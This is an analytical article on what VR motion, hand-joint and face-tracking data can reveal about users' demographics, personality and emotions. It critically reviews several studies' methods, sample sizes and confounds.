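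The two studies agree on height. Both found that it could be inferred well from motion in a game that people play standing up, though their scores are not on the same scale because one estimated height in centimetres and the other sorted people into two height groups.

### What remains when height is gone

A researcher can test whether movement reveals sex or age apart from body size by removing height from the data. *You Can't Hide Behind Your Headset*, by Pier Paolo Tricomi and others (2023), came close to doing this. The researchers regarded raw headset height as a source of bias, because it changes with shoes and posture, and replaced positions with measures of movement, such as how far the head travelled and how much it bobbed over five readings. They also converted rotations into turning speeds.

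In VR, 18 women and 17 men guided a virtual copy of an industrial robot arm to pick up a bolt and put it in a box. They controlled it by pressing buttons or moving their own arms, and in some rounds they also had to do sums. The models reached a macro-averaged F1 of up to 82% for sex and 90% for age, on people left out of training. The age groups were 23 to 30 and 31 to 69, a much wider range than in the other laboratory study.

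These scores draw on eye data as well as body motion, because the headset also recorded pupil size and how wide the eyes were open. The researchers found that the eye sensors were the main reason profiling worked better in VR than in their augmented reality (AR) experiment. Pupils tend to get smaller with age, so pupil size could account for a good part of the age result. Each test set was also small, at about a fifth of the participants, or seven people.

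The AR experiment used only the head movements of 34 participants, who wore see-through smart glasses and walked around outdoors looking for virtual targets. The models did worse on age than a baseline that guessed each age group at random, as often as it appeared in the training data. The participants were all between 19 and 29, and the task was to separate those under 25 from the rest, so there may have been no difference to detect.

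An identification experiment gives better evidence that movement style is distinctive without body size. In *Deep Motion Masking for Secure, Usable, and Scalable Real-Time Anonymization*, Nair, Guo and colleagues (2023) trained a network to recognise 500 Beat Saber players from 30-second recordings. With all 21 values, it identified the player in 98.1% of recordings. With the head and all positions removed, leaving only the rotation of the left hand, it still identified 92.8%, and with just one of the four numbers that describe that rotation, 84.2%.

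Rotation does not directly measure height or reach, so the way a person turns a hand must be highly individual. But the network had more than three hours of earlier recordings of each of the 500 players, and each player could turn the wrist in an unmistakable way even if the women shared no pattern that set them apart from the men.

*Vulnerability of machine learning models for gender recognition in Virtual Reality* (Kraiem and Davoust, 2026) tested models that accurately classified sex from public VR datasets. It applied more than 100 kinds of change to the movement data and measured how often the predicted sex changed. Small, local changes had little effect, while coordinated changes to the overall style of movement, or to the consistency of the measurements, had a much larger one. This suggests that the models depend on broad properties of how a person moves and how large the movements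 are, rather than on a particular gesture.

Another demanding test is to train a model in one app and try it in another. *VR ProfiLens* gives scores by type of app, but these measure how well profiling worked within each type, so they don't provide this test. A model that has learned sex from height in an archery game should still work in a shooting game, since both are played standing, but it could fail badly in a flight simulator, where a seated man's headset may be lower than a standing woman's. Anything it has learned about how people draw a bow wouldn't help there either. Research on identification supports some caution, because models that recognise people accurately within one app have had only limited success in others.

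There is still little research on these inferences. The few demographic papers in the review by Ibragimov and colleagues include the robot-arm study and *Are You Anonymous?* (2023), a short conference paper by Yeonju Jang and others about inferring personal information from nonverbal behaviour in VR.

### Telling children from adults

Inferring age has the most obvious legitimate use, since a platform might want to keep children out of adult spaces. A player who walks around with a headset 110 centimetres above the floor is almost certainly a child. But a seated adult's eyes can be at about the same height as a standing child's, so the system must first work out whether the player is sitting. Many people are as tall as adults by their mid-teens, so only the way they move could reveal their age.

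*Reaching Motion Characterization Across Childhood via Augmented Reality Games* (2025) trained a neural network to predict the ages of children aged about 6 to 17 from their arm motions. Its predictions had a root-mean-square error of 2.77 years, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large mistakes. When the children were sorted into four equal groups by age, the network separated the youngest and oldest best and often confused 9- and 10-year-olds with younger children.

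The children's ages didn't vary enormously, so guessing the average age for every child would give an error of only about 3.3 years, if the ages were spread evenly within the four groups. Predicting age from arm movement reduced that error by roughly a sixth, to 2.77 years.

The pattern of confusion is a bigger problem for age checks. The researchers concluded that children aged 6 to 10 move in broadly similar ways, those aged 11 to 13 are in transition, and those aged 14 to 17 have fully given up childlike strategies. If that is right, the biggest change in movement happens years before adulthood. A platform that admits people at 18 has to separate 17-year-olds from 19-year-olds, and motion seems to help least with this. It would work better for a threshold around 12, though with many errors near that age.

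Other recent proposals for checking age in headsets use images. *OcularAge* (2025) estimates children's ages from images of the iris and the area around the eye, and suggests running such a check on the headset instead of asking users to type in their age. *Dorsal Hand Images for Immersive (XR) and Privacy-preserving Age Assurance* (2026) uses images of the back of the hand. Both methods need camera images, so an ordinary app would have to rely on height and movement instead, or on a result that the headset's maker passes to it.

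### Guessing one fact through another

A model that infers marital status from how people swing a saber is probably relying on age, since marriage itself doesn't change the swing. Nair and colleagues suspect that employment is also inferred through age. *Exploring the Privacy Risks of Adversarial VR Game Design* (2022), an earlier paper about games built to extract personal data, explicitly relied on this kind of proxy inference. According to the paper, height, arm span and the distance between the eyes correlate with sex, while eyesight, reaction time and fitness correlate with age.

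Each step in such a chain loses accuracy. For example, a hypothetical group is half young and half old, and 20% of the young people and 70% of the old people are married. Someone who knew everyone's age group and guessed that the old were married and the young were not would be right 75% of the time. A model that identified the age group correctly 78% of the time and applied the same rule would be right about 64% of the time. Guessing that everyone was unmarried would be right 55% of the time.

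The body motion results in *VR ProfiLens* look like a chain of this kind. Age and marital status have the same reported split, 65% to 35%, so their F1 scores are easier to compare than most. Marital status scored lower than age in all seven types of app, ranging from 42 to 63, while age ranged from 63 to 70. This would happen if the models were inferring marital status from age, but also if they were mostly guessing.

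To test whether a model is relying on age as a proxy for marital status, a researcher could compare married and unmarried people of the same age. To test whether motion reveals sex beyond height, they could compare men and women of the same height. If accuracy falls to 50% in the matched groups, the motion data gave the model no evidence beyond age or height. A simpler check is to have a second model predict from age alone and see whether the motion model is more accurate.

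If an advertiser correctly infers that a player is married, in one respect it doesn't matter to the player whether the clue was age or something else. It also matters little that the inference would be unimpressive as science, because the advertiser needs a list of likely customers rather than an explanation.

When a model infers a trait from a proxy, the proxy determines which people it repeatedly misclassifies. A model that infers sex from height will keep misclassifying tall women as men in every standing app they use, and more recordings won't correct it. Headset height was also a top feature for ethnicity in *VR ProfiLens*, so participants whose height was unusual for their group were more likely to get the wrong label. A model trained on those 20 people could be wrong about whole populations in which height and ethnicity are related differently.

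The proxy also determines how much the observer learns. If a model guesses marital status entirely from age, a platform that already has the user's date of birth learns nothing new, since it could have made the same guess without the headset. For a stranger who sees only an avatar, both the guess and the age behind it are new information. When several inferences depend on one measurement, hiding that measurement weakens all of them. For example, someone who plays sitting down hides their height, and with it much of what a model would use to guess their sex.

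## What hand-joint tracking adds

A controller is rigid, so its position and rotation show where the hand went and which way it turned, but almost nothing about the hand itself. An app that tracks bare hands also records how each finger bends, and it could measure the size of the hands, which doesn't change when a person sits down.

The extra detail from hand-joint tracking can be very distinctive. In *Identifying Users by Their Hand Tracking Data in Augmented and Virtual Reality*, Liebers, Brockel and colleagues (2022) recorded 16 people in two sessions as they used eight interface elements, such as buttons and sliders. Their models recognised the participants across sessions with up to 95% accuracy. But sensors that record more values don't always reveal more. In *BehaVR*, Jarin and colleagues identified people better from body motion and facial expressions than from hand joints.

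### Measuring a finger from two points

In the OpenXR standard, the "proximal" point of the index finger is the knuckle where the finger meets the hand, and the "intermediate" point is the next joint along. The distance between them approximates the length of the bone in between. Suppose a headset places the knuckle at (0.112, 1.043, −0.305) and the next joint at (0.130, 1.071, −0.281), in metres. The differences along the three axes are 18, 28 and 24 millimetres, so the length is:

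√(18² + 28² + 24²) = √1,684 ≈ 41 millimetres

When the hand moves or a finger curls, the joints' coordinates change, but the distance between the joints at either end of a bone (41 millimetres, for example) should stay the same because bones don't bend. Every reading therefore measures the same length, and an app can average thousands of them to reduce random error. Adding the segments from the wrist to the tip of the middle finger gives roughly the length of the hand.

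Hand length would be a moderately good clue to sex. If men's hands average 194 millimetres and women's 181, with a standard deviation of 10 within each sex, which is roughly what surveys of adults find, a cut-off halfway between the averages would classify about 74% of people correctly. Height is a better clue in a standing app, but hand length would work just as well when the user is seated, as in a flight simulator. Hand size is a much weaker clue to age, because hands stop growing by adulthood. The age check that uses images of the back of the hand can also use the skin's appearance, which joint data doesn't include.

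### Measured hands and template hands

The calculation reveals something about the wearer only if the platform reports the wearer's actual hand size. Meta's software appears to do so in a limited way. The Khronos Group's documentation of a Meta extension describes a "currently measured scale", which the headset applies to the joints by default. An app can read this number, or set the scale to 1.0 to receive the joints at a standard size.

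The standard hand is a template that contains each joint's resting position and thickness, and how the joints connect. According to the Khronos Group, this data stays constant while the app is connected to the headset's tracking software. So Meta's software seems to enlarge or shrink one skeleton to fit everybody. If a finger segment is 38 millimetres long in the template and the wearer's scale is 1.08, the app receives a segment of 41 millimetres, and every other bone is also 8% longer than in the template.

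If that is how it works, the two dozen segments in each hand contain only one measurement of the wearer. An app could use them to detect large hands, but not an unusually short little finger. It could read the scale directly, without calculating distances.

### Positions, rotations and what they mix together

In *VR ProfiLens*, Jarin and colleagues gave their models the same five one-second statistics as for body motion, calculated for each joint's position and rotation, rather than bone lengths. A decision tree tests one feature at a time, so it would need many tests to approximate the subtraction and squaring in the example above. Averaging positions over one second can also distort the length. If the 41-millimetre segment swings steadily through a right angle during that second, the average positions of its two ends are only 37 millimetres apart.

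To see what the models relied on, Jarin and colleagues merged the features into 52, one for the position and one for the rotation of each of 26 joints. Predictions about demographics depended mainly on positions. Predictions about behaviour and mental health, including fear of heights, depended more on rotations, and those about physical fitness used both.

The headset measures each hand joint from a fixed point in the room, so the position of a fingertip also depends on where the player is standing and how high they hold the hand. Turning the palm over changes the rotation of all 26 points even if no finger bends, and a controller would record that turn too. These measurements alone therefore don't establish that hand size reveals a person's sex or that hand movement reveals their character.

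Researchers could separate these clues by subtracting the wrist's position from the other joints' positions and measuring each joint's rotation relative to its neighbour. The remaining data would describe the hand's shape and the bend of the fingers. Researchers could also test whether a model can infer hand length, which is missing from the *VR ProfiLens* results.

### Sex, age and ethnicity from bare hands

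The table below gives the lowest and highest F1 scores across the seven types of app, as percentages. The constant-guess baseline is the F1 score for the more common answer, and would be half as high as a macro average.

| Attribute | Split among participants | Constant guess | Hand joints | Body motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 55% male, 45% female | 71 | 61 to 87 | 65 to 94 |
| Age | 65% under 30, 35% older | 79 | 63 to 83 | 63 to 70 |
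| Ethnicity | 65% Asian, 35% other | 79 | 61 to 80 | 51 to 73 |
| Marital status | 65% unmarried, 35% married | 79 | 52 to 82 | 42 to 63 |
| Concentration | 65% good, 35% poor | 79 | 59 to 80 | 48 to 73 |
| Openness | 60% open, 40% neutral | 75 | 61 to 84 | 62 to 71 |
| Emotional stability | 50% stable, 45% unstable | 69 | 66 to 77 | 53 to 78 |
| Extraversion | 50% extrovert, 45% introvert | 69 | 52 to 74 | 45 to 65 |

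On average, predictions from hand joints were worse than those from body motion for sex (73 against 83) but better for age (73 against 68) and ethnicity (73 against 65). The comparison isn't entirely fair, because participants always used the controllers first and had some practice by the time they switched to hand tracking.

The apps that best revealed users' sex also differed between controllers and bare hands. With controllers, the score for inferring sex was 90 in the shooting app and 78 in the gorilla game. With bare hands, the shooting app had the lowest score, 61, and the gorilla game the highest, 87. The paper's discussion overlooks this difference and lists sex as at high risk of being inferred from both sensor groups in social, rhythm, shooting and archery apps, although the hand-joint scores for those apps range from 61 to 75.

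I would be a mistake to look for a reason in how gorillas use their hands.

With only 20 people, a model that is right about 15 of them has a 95% confidence interval for accuracy of about 51% to 91%, which includes both the 61% and the 87%.

If the F1 scores are for the most common answer, most of the hand-joint results for age and ethnicity are worse than always guessing that answer. If the scores are macro averages, as the eye-gaze results suggest, all the age and ethnicity results are well above the baseline. But the averages for sex, age, ethnicity, marital status, concentration, openness and emotional stability are oddly uniform, all falling between 70 and 74. Hands differ physically by sex but hardly by marital status, so such similar scores for both are suspicious. The models may partly be grouping participants who moved alike for some other reason, and with so few people, one such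 group can match several labels.

Marital status is a useful check on this. If models infer it from age, they shouldn't predict it better than they predict age. They never did with controllers, but with bare hands in the social apps they scored 78 for marital status and 63 for age. It seems much more likely that differences of 15 points can arise by chance in this study than that hand movement reveals marital status in some way that doesn't involve age.

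### Personality and concentration

The labels for concentration and personality are self-reported. The hand-joint scores for concentration range from 59 in Beat Saber to 80 in the flight simulators, although the paper's text gives a range of 75 to 82. Scores for extraversion are lower, and those for emotional stability vary least between apps.

Liebers, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) studied personality more directly in *Predicting Personality Traits from Hand-Tracking and Typing Behavior in Extended Reality*. Twenty people typed on a physical or virtual keyboard on two days, sometimes in full VR and sometimes in augmented virtuality, a mostly virtual scene that includes real objects. The researchers tried to predict personality from the hand-tracking data and the keystrokes, and the hand tracking contributed most of the predictive power.

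Their best model had an R² of 0.4456. R² compares a model's squared errors with those from guessing the average score for everyone, so 0 means no improvement and 1 means perfect prediction. The model's typical error was √(1 − 0.4456), or about 74%, of the error from guessing the average. If a trait's scores had a standard deviation of 0.8 points on a five-point scale, the model would typically miss by about 0.6 points.

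This would be a strong result if the model was tested on people who were not in its training data. It would be much weaker if the model had trained on the same people's typing from the study's other day, because it could then identify each typist and repeat their score. It is also the best result from several models, and the sample was only 20 people.

Other research on typing gives some reason for caution. In *Exploring the Impacts of HEXACO Personality Traits on Text Composition and Transcription* (2025), openness, honesty-humility and agreeableness influenced how people copied text, but no single trait consistently predicted every measure of performance. Extraversion did not correlate strongly with performance in copying or composing.

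### Telling beginners from experienced users

A system that could recognise beginners might offer them help before they got stuck. Zafar, Prosun and Chaudhry (2025), in *Behavioral Biometrics for Automatic Detection of User Familiarity in VR*, tested this kind of recognition with 13 people who had no VR experience and 13 who did, by their own ratings. Each person opened a virtual door by typing four-digit codes on a keypad. They typed each of four codes ten times with bare hands and ten times with a controller, in sessions at least a month apart. Half started with bare hands and half with the controller.

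The models received 50 to 120 frames of movement at a time, or about 0.7 to 1.7 seconds. They were trained on data from 20 people and tested on the other six, three from each group. The best accuracy was 92.05% with bare hands and 83.42% with controllers. A model trained on controller data and tested on bare hands reached 78.89%. Training on both kinds of data raised the best accuracy to 94.19%.

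These are the highest scores from many attempts. Zafar and colleagues tried eight types of neural network and reported results for the best three, each with eight lengths of recording and four codes, for a total of 96 results per method. The results with bare hands ranged from 58.57% to 92.05% and averaged about 75%, while those with controllers averaged about 68%. The test set also had only six participants, so even a model that classified all six correctly would have a 95% confidence interval for accuracy of 54% to 100%.

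The study's models used only the path of the dominant hand through space, and a controller records much the same thing, so the study doesn't show that finger movements reveal who is a beginner. The order of the codes could explain some of the difference between the two methods, since participants typed them in a fixed order with bare hands and in a random order with controllers. The best bare-hand result came from the last code, even though beginners had already practised 30 times by then. Zafar and colleagues suggest that the code's right-to-left movement forced beginners to adjust again.

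Jarin and colleagues also inferred VR experience from hand joints, with F1 scores from 55 in Beat Saber to 82 in the shooting app. Experience is worth inferring mainly because it can confound the other results. If the participants who reported good concentration had also used VR more, a model that appeared to detect concentration could be detecting only their experience.

### Where the signal breaks

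Headset cameras see the hands from roughly where the wearer's eyes are, so the back of the hand often hides the fingers, especially during typing. One hand can also cover the other, and both can drop out of view. While the software is tracking a hand, the OpenXR standard requires it to supply positions for all 26 points on that hand, so it has to estimate any it can't see. Those estimates may reflect how fingers usually bend more than how this person's fingers are bending. A model trained on such data could learn when tracking tends to fail, which depends on the lighting and the game as well as the player.

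If the headset's estimates of hand length were typically off by 10 millimetres, too long for some people and too short for others, the simple cut-off would identify sex correctly about 68% of the time instead of 74%. Averaging more readings wouldn't help if the headset made the same error for the same person every time.

A model may also fail on a different headset. Godot's *OpenXR hand tracking*, a guide for users of a free game engine, warns developers that hand tracking works differently across OpenXR systems. If another maker uses a different template, a model could misclassify a change of headset as a change of hand. W3C's *WebXR Hand Input Module*, the standard for hand tracking on the web, also allows a browser to change the update rate at any time, for reasons that include battery power and privacy. An early privacy review of that interface called for browsers to round the data or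 add noise if it was precise enough to single out a user. Herath (2020) asked the designers how a browser maker should determine whether the data was that precise.

Having so many features is a problem even when tracking works perfectly. A common model of the hand has 27 independent movements, six for the wrist and 21 for the fingers, so most of the 182 numbers in each hand's reading overlap. *VR ProfiLens* turned them into 1,820 features and trained on 16 people at a time. A feature unrelated to sex might have a 50% chance of putting each person on the correct side of a cut-off. It would still separate at least 12 of the 16 correctly, in one direction or the other, about 8% of the time. Among 1,820 such features, about 140 would do this by chance. Testing on new people shows that these features don't predict sex, but they can still keep the model from using one that does. A model given only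 the measured hand scale would have one feature, making it much clearer what can be inferred from hand size.

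## Inferring emotional state from the face and from movement

Of the sensor groups, facial expression data seems closest to what a person feels. Inferring happiness from raised mouth corners takes four steps. Cameras inside the headset film parts of the face, and software turns the images into a weight for each facial movement. A researcher or a model then treats certain movements as one expression, such as a smile, and labels that expression with an emotion. The first two steps are engineering, and they work well enough to animate an avatar. The last step assumes that the expression indicates the emotion, and psychologists disagree about whether it does.

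### From a raised cheek to the word "happy"

*VR ProfiLens* (Jarin et al.) assigns elements 5, 6, 33 and 34 of Meta's older face-tracking list to happiness. The list is alphabetical and the headset measures each side of the face separately, so 5 and 6 are the left and right cheek raisers, and 33 and 34 are the left and right lip corner pullers. The cheek raiser and lip corner puller are action units 6 and 12 in the Facial Action Coding System, and together they make a smile that reaches the eyes.

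Here is the full mapping, with the element numbers turned into names:

| Emotion | Facial movements | Elements | Shared with fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | Cheek raiser, lip corner puller | 4 | 0 |
| Contempt | Left lip corner puller, dimpler | 3 | 0 |
| Disgust | Nose wrinkler, lip corner depressor, lower lip depressor | 6 | 2 |
| Anger | Brow lowerer, upper lid raiser, lid tightener, lip tightener | 8 | 6 |
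| Sadness | Inner brow raiser, brow lowerer, lip corner depressor | 6 | 6 |
| Surprise | Inner and outer brow raisers, upper lid raiser, jaw drop | 7 | 7 |
| Fear | Everything in sadness and surprise, plus lid tightener and lip stretcher | 15 | – |

Happiness is distinct from most of the other emotions, but every element of surprise and sadness is also an element of fear. If an app scored each emotion by averaging its elements, a face with all 15 fear elements at 0.5 and everything else at 0 would score 0.5 for fear, surprise and sadness, and 0.38 for anger. A trained model can do better by also learning which movements are absent, but the seven emotions overlap more than their separate names suggest.

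Some of the overlap is specific to this table. Standard descriptions of a fearful face don't usually include lowered lip corners, and without them sadness would share four of its six elements with fear instead of all six. Researchers also disagree about whether the upper lip raiser signals disgust. Jarin and colleagues list it as a non-emotional movement, while *FRAME VR* (Sribabu, Rai and colleagues, 2026), a study of films that respond to the viewer's face, uses it together with the nose wrinkler as the sign of disgust.

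Visible facial movements don't even reliably show which muscles are active. *emg2face* (2026), a study of facial animation from muscle signals, reports that electrical recordings of the muscles agree with action units detected in video on when a movement occurred, but not consistently on which muscle produced it. The recordings also detect teeth clenching, which barely changes the shape of the face.

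### Recognising expressions that people make on request

The simplest way to test emotion recognition is to ask people to make faces, because the researcher then knows which answer to expect. *EmojiHeroVR* (Ortmann, Wang and Putzar, 2024) did this with a game in which emojis slid towards the player, who had about a second to copy each one. The emojis showed anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise or a neutral expression. The 37 players wore a Quest Pro headset while two webcams filmed the uncovered part of the face. Before the game, they spent about ten minutes learning to make the expressions.

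The game produced 2,590 attempts. Three students looked at one picture from each and recognised the intended emotion 72% of the time on average. The researchers then threw out every attempt that fewer than two of the students had recognised, about a quarter of the total. They trained an image model on pictures of 21 players, used pictures of eight others to choose its settings and tested it on the remaining eight players.

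The headset recorded its own face-tracking output during the same game. *Unimodal and Multimodal Static Facial Expression Recognition for Virtual Reality Users* (Ortmann, Wang and Putzar, 2024) tested how well emotions could be recognized from that output without any pictures. Each expression was a single reading of 63 numbers. The best model was logistic regression, which scores each emotion by multiplying each number by a learned weight and adding up the results.

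In *Occlusion-Robust Multimodal Emotion Recognition in VR*, Nierula, Tomotaki-Dawoud and colleagues (2026) tried a different way to infer emotion when a headset hides the upper face. Three cameras filmed the lower face, and seven sensors in a mask attached to the headset recorded the electrical activity of facial muscles. The 20 participants saw the name of an emotion for two seconds, tried to feel it, and then copied a strong expression from a photograph for six seconds. The researchers trained their models on 18 participants and tested them on the other two.

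All of these tests used the same seven classes in equal or nearly equal numbers, so random guessing would be right about 14% of the time.

| Study | Signal | New people in the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ortmann and colleagues, *EmojiHeroVR* | Webcam pictures | 8 | 70% |
| Ortmann and colleagues, same game | Quest Pro face tracking | 8 | 73% |
| Ortmann and colleagues, same game | Both | 8 | 80% |
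| Nierula and colleagues | Pictures of the lower face | 2 | 40% |
| Nierula and colleagues | Muscle signals | 2 | 46% |
| Nierula and colleagues | Both | 2 | 50% |

Only the 73% figure describes what an app could do with a consumer headset alone. The other methods need an external camera pointed at the wearer or electrodes on the skin.

Accuracy for individual emotions varied widely around that average. The face-tracking models recognised 98% of the happy faces but fewer than half of the angry ones, and they mistook at least 22 of the 54 angry faces for disgust. Nierula and colleagues' best model varied similarly, scoring 84% for surprise and 75% for happiness but only 23% for anger and 21% for disgust. They point out that people often lower their brows in anger, sadness and fear, so a sensor on the muscle that lowers them can't distinguish these emotions by itself.

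There are two reasons to expect accuracy below 73% in practice, even for posed expressions. The first is that this figure excludes the quarter of attempts that the students found unclear. If the model had done no better than chance on those, its accuracy on all attempts would have been about 58%. The second is that, for each attempt, the researchers used the face-tracking reading from the instant when the game's own model had the highest confidence that the player was making the correct expression. An app tracking an ordinary user has no information about which expression is correct, so it can't select readings this way.

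A developer would still have to collect headset data, because existing models do poorly on people wearing headsets. Ortmann and colleagues trained an image model on a large collection of faces from the web. It recognised 82% of expressions in studio photographs of amateur actors, but only about 35% of those made by their headset wearers. Covering the upper face with a black rectangle in the training pictures didn't help. Nierula and colleagues got 16% from a standard face-analysis program, barely above chance.

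### Familiar faces and new ones

Nierula and colleagues' models also performed much better on people included in the training data than on new people. The best models reached macro-averaged F1 scores of about 0.95 on data from the 18 people used in training. The highest score on the two new people was 0.51, the average of 0.66 for one person and 0.36 for the other.

The 0.95 is probably too high even for people whose data was used in training. The researchers cut the recordings into one-second windows that started a quarter of a second apart, so neighbouring windows shared three-quarters of their data. They picked validation samples at random from the same 18 people, so a model could get a window right because it had trained on a near copy. Measuring how well a system recognises the expressions of someone in its training data would require training it on one session and testing it on another,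 ideally on a different day.

The 0.51 may also be too high, because it is the best score from many combinations of model and signal that the researchers tested on the same two people. The combination with the highest validation score, 0.952, scored only 0.29 on those two people.

The Quest Pro results also varied between groups. The logistic regression model was right 82% of the time on the eight players used to choose its settings and 73% of the time on the final eight. Choosing settings that suited the first group would account for some of the difference, but with so few people, the groups could also have differed in how clearly they made faces. An app maker who wanted reliable results could ask each new user to make a set of known expressions first. Some face-tracking systems already include a similar step to measure how far a person can move each part of the face.

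### What happens when nobody asks for a face

An advertiser or game designer would want to know how people feel when they aren't performing. Sribabu and colleagues tested whether this can be inferred from the Quest Pro's face-tracking output alone. They showed 45 adults 14 film clips chosen to provoke sadness, happiness, disgust, fear, anger or surprise. Participants were told to watch as if in public and hide their feelings, which makes the test harder than ordinary viewing.

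Afterwards each person watched an avatar replay their own facial movements and labelled them. A trained annotator combined these labels with the person's earlier report, the emotion the clip was meant to provoke and the judgments of other annotators. This produced 5,314 expressions with an emotion label. About half were brief, typically lasting a third of a second. The Quest Pro's rate for facial data is about 30 readings a second, according to *Meta-Guardian* (Sood, Selvaraj and Qu, 2025), a proposal for filtering such data inside the headset. At that rate an app would get about ten readings of a brief expression.

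The researchers trained a small neural network on 44 of the 45 participants, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each participant. The network identified the correct emotion 32.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 28.3% to 36.2%), while always predicting the most common emotion would have been right about 24% of the time. Its macro-averaged F1, which weights all six emotions equally, was only 0.146. Random guessing would have scored about 0.16, so the network seems to have gained its accuracy by favouring the common emotions. It was better at detecting whether any expression had occurred, with a macro-averaged F1 of 0.685, against 0.480 for always predicting the more common answer.

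A second model, given only the timeline of the clips, was right 70.3% of the time. When a model was given both the face and the timeline, accuracy fell to 43.3%. The labels favoured the timeline, because they were based partly on the emotion that each clip was meant to provoke. But an app has similar information about what it shows. If it has just shown someone a spider, it could guess "fear" without any face tracking. A study that claims to recognise emotion from faces therefore has to show that its model hasn't learned the timeline instead.

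Models trained on restrained expressions also did poorly on posed ones. Sribabu and colleagues tested their models on 1,421 recordings from the emoji game, with neutral faces left out. The models were right 32.4% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guessing. Models trained on the game's own players had been more than twice as accurate, even with one more class to distinguish.

The same paper reports a separate experiment that compares facial movement with the viewer's own account of a feeling. Thirty-six women watched films cut from television restaurant inspections, full of mouldy burgers and cockroaches. During one of the three films, the headset measured the nose wrinkler and upper lip raiser and compared the peak in each scene with a ten-second recording of the same viewer's resting face. If the resting average is μ and the standard deviation is σ, the rule was:

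- weak reading: peak below μ + σ
- strong reading: peak above μ + 3σ
- middle reading: anything between

After a strong reading, the film moved to a less disgusting scene if it had one left.

Only half of the 144 attempts gave a usable reading, and 11 of the 36 viewers never gave one. Some scenes were too short, and some faces hardly moved. Viewers rated the scenes without a reading 4.0 out of 10 for disgust on average, compared with 3.8 for the others, so a missing reading isn't evidence that the viewer felt nothing.

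Where the headset did get a reading, bigger facial movements went with more reported disgust. The correlation was only 0.34 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.54), so facial movement accounted for about 12% of the variation in reported disgust. Of the 54 strong readings, 21 came from scenes that the viewer had rated 2 or lower.

The rule itself could explain some of these false alarms. If a viewer's resting average is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.01, any movement above 0.05 counts as strong, even though 0.05 is only a twentieth of the headset's maximum. Comparing people with their own resting face is sensible because faces differ, but it means a tiny twitch can count as strong if the person's face is very still at rest.

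### Emotion from the head and hands

Most headsets have no cameras pointing at the face, so for many users an app would have to infer emotion from movement. Researchers often describe emotion on two scales instead of with words like "fear". Valence is how pleasant the feeling is, and arousal is how activated the person is. Joy and panic are both high in arousal but at opposite ends of the valence scale, while boredom is low in arousal and mildly unpleasant.

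Movement is probably a better indicator of arousal than of valence. An excited player and a frightened one may both move quickly, so speed alone doesn't show which of them is enjoying the experience.

*Real-time emotion recognition in virtual reality from behavioral motion*, a 2025 conference paper by Kulishova and Sylantiev, describes a system that classifies motion as joy, focus, boredom, anxiety or stress. The system samples head and hand data from a Quest 2 headset 90 times a second and splits the data into overlapping two-second windows. For each window, it calculates features such as average speed, how fast the head turns, the hands' distance from the head and whether one hand is higher than the other. It also measures jerk, which is how abruptly acceleration changes, and uses a Fourier transform to find rhythms in the movement.

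The study's weakness is its labels. For each emotion, the researchers recorded a participant making movements that they considered typical of it: dance-like for joy, calm and smooth for focus, slow for boredom, rapid and nervous for anxiety, and aggressive for stress. They then wrote a rule that assigned groups of movements to emotions according to their size, speed and rhythm. Even a model that predicted these labels perfectly would only have learned to tell fast movements from slow ones and smooth movements from jerky ones. The experiment would need to test whether bored people actually move slowly, but the researchers assumed this when they created the labels.

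Studies that ask people how they feel provide better evidence because they avoid this circularity. In 2017 Benjamin Li and colleagues at Stanford published a set of 73 immersive videos that viewers had rated for valence and arousal while the headset tracked their head movements. More varied side-to-side turning went with more pleasant ratings, and the up-and-down angle of the head was related to arousal.

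It still doesn't show that an app could read a viewer's mood from head movement, because the videos differed in what there was to look at. A pleasant beach may have something interesting on every side, an unpleasant scene may have one thing that people stare at, and a video with something overhead will make everyone look up. Head movement may therefore reveal only which video is playing, which is information the app already has. A stronger test would check whether head movement could distinguish between people who watched the same video but felt differently about it.

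This problem is worse in games, which demand particular movements. Someone playing Beat Saber on a hard level swings quickly whatever their mood. A model would have to compare the player with other people on the same level, or with the same player on another day, before it could attribute a change in speed to mood.

### Age, sex and ethnicity from facial movement

Jarin and colleagues used facial expression data to predict mostly lasting attributes of their 20 participants, such as age and sex, and didn't track how anyone's feelings changed during the apps. The closest they came was a survey question about whether participants had experienced stress during the study. They also gave each type of app an expected mood, such as positive for the social worlds and mostly negative for flight simulators and shooting games, but they based it on the kind of activity, not on players' reports. Their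 "emotional stability" score is a measure of personality.

These are the F1 scores from facial data alone, as percentages, across the seven types of app:

| Attribute | Range | Average | Constant guess, common answer | Constant guess, macro average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (under 30 or not) | 65 to 88 | 76 | 79 | 39 |
| Sex | 65 to 78 | 71 | 71 | 35 |
| Ethnicity (Asian or other) | 78 to 86 | 82 | 79 | 39 |
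| Marital status | 40 to 55 | 49 | 79 | 39 |

If Jarin and colleagues scored only the most common answer, the face data gave almost no information about sex, and the ethnicity predictions were at most 7 points better than labeling everyone Asian. If they used macro averages, which seems more likely from the eye-gaze results, the scores for these three attributes are all far above the baseline, but the score for marital status is close to the roughly 50 that a model would get by guessing at random.

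Ethnicity was inferred more accurately from the face than from body motion or hand joints, and the accuracy varied little between apps. This is the most surprising result, because the facial weights leave out skin colour. The scale that Zhang and colleagues use is also relative to each person's maximum movement, so two people with different faces should get the same number for the same effort.

Trackers may not keep facial anatomy out of the expression weights perfectly. If the software slightly misreads a person's relaxed eyelid as partly closed, it will do so in every reading from that person and make similar errors for people with similar eyelids. A model could then learn about anatomy from weights that were meant to exclude it. The results for face length fit this explanation loosely. Facial data gave F1 scores of 56 to 80 for estimating face length within half a centimetre, better than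 body motion in every type of app. But guessing the average for everyone would probably be that accurate for about half of adults, and the conversion to F1 is again unexplained.

Sribabu and colleagues subtract each person's resting face from the data and divide by how far that person can move each part of the face. Jarin and colleagues describe no such step, but applying it would be a fairly simple way to check what their ethnicity model uses. If the ethnicity score fell to the baseline, the model had been using errors in the resting face. If the score stayed high, the model must have been using something in how people move, or a chance pattern among 20 people.

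Jarin and colleagues found that sideways jaw movement, sucked-in lips and a raised chin were among the most useful features for inferring age in most types of app. They suggest that older and younger users differ around the chin, jaw and lips. The older group was aged 30 to 40, so visible ageing would be a modest clue.

Their emotional names for features also need careful interpretation. In the social apps, the "surprise", "disgust" and "happy" features helped to predict age and sex. "Surprise" includes dropping the jaw, which people do constantly when they talk. The social apps were the ones where participants could chat with strangers, so a high ranking for "surprise" might mean that some participants talked more than others.

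### Do faces reveal feelings?

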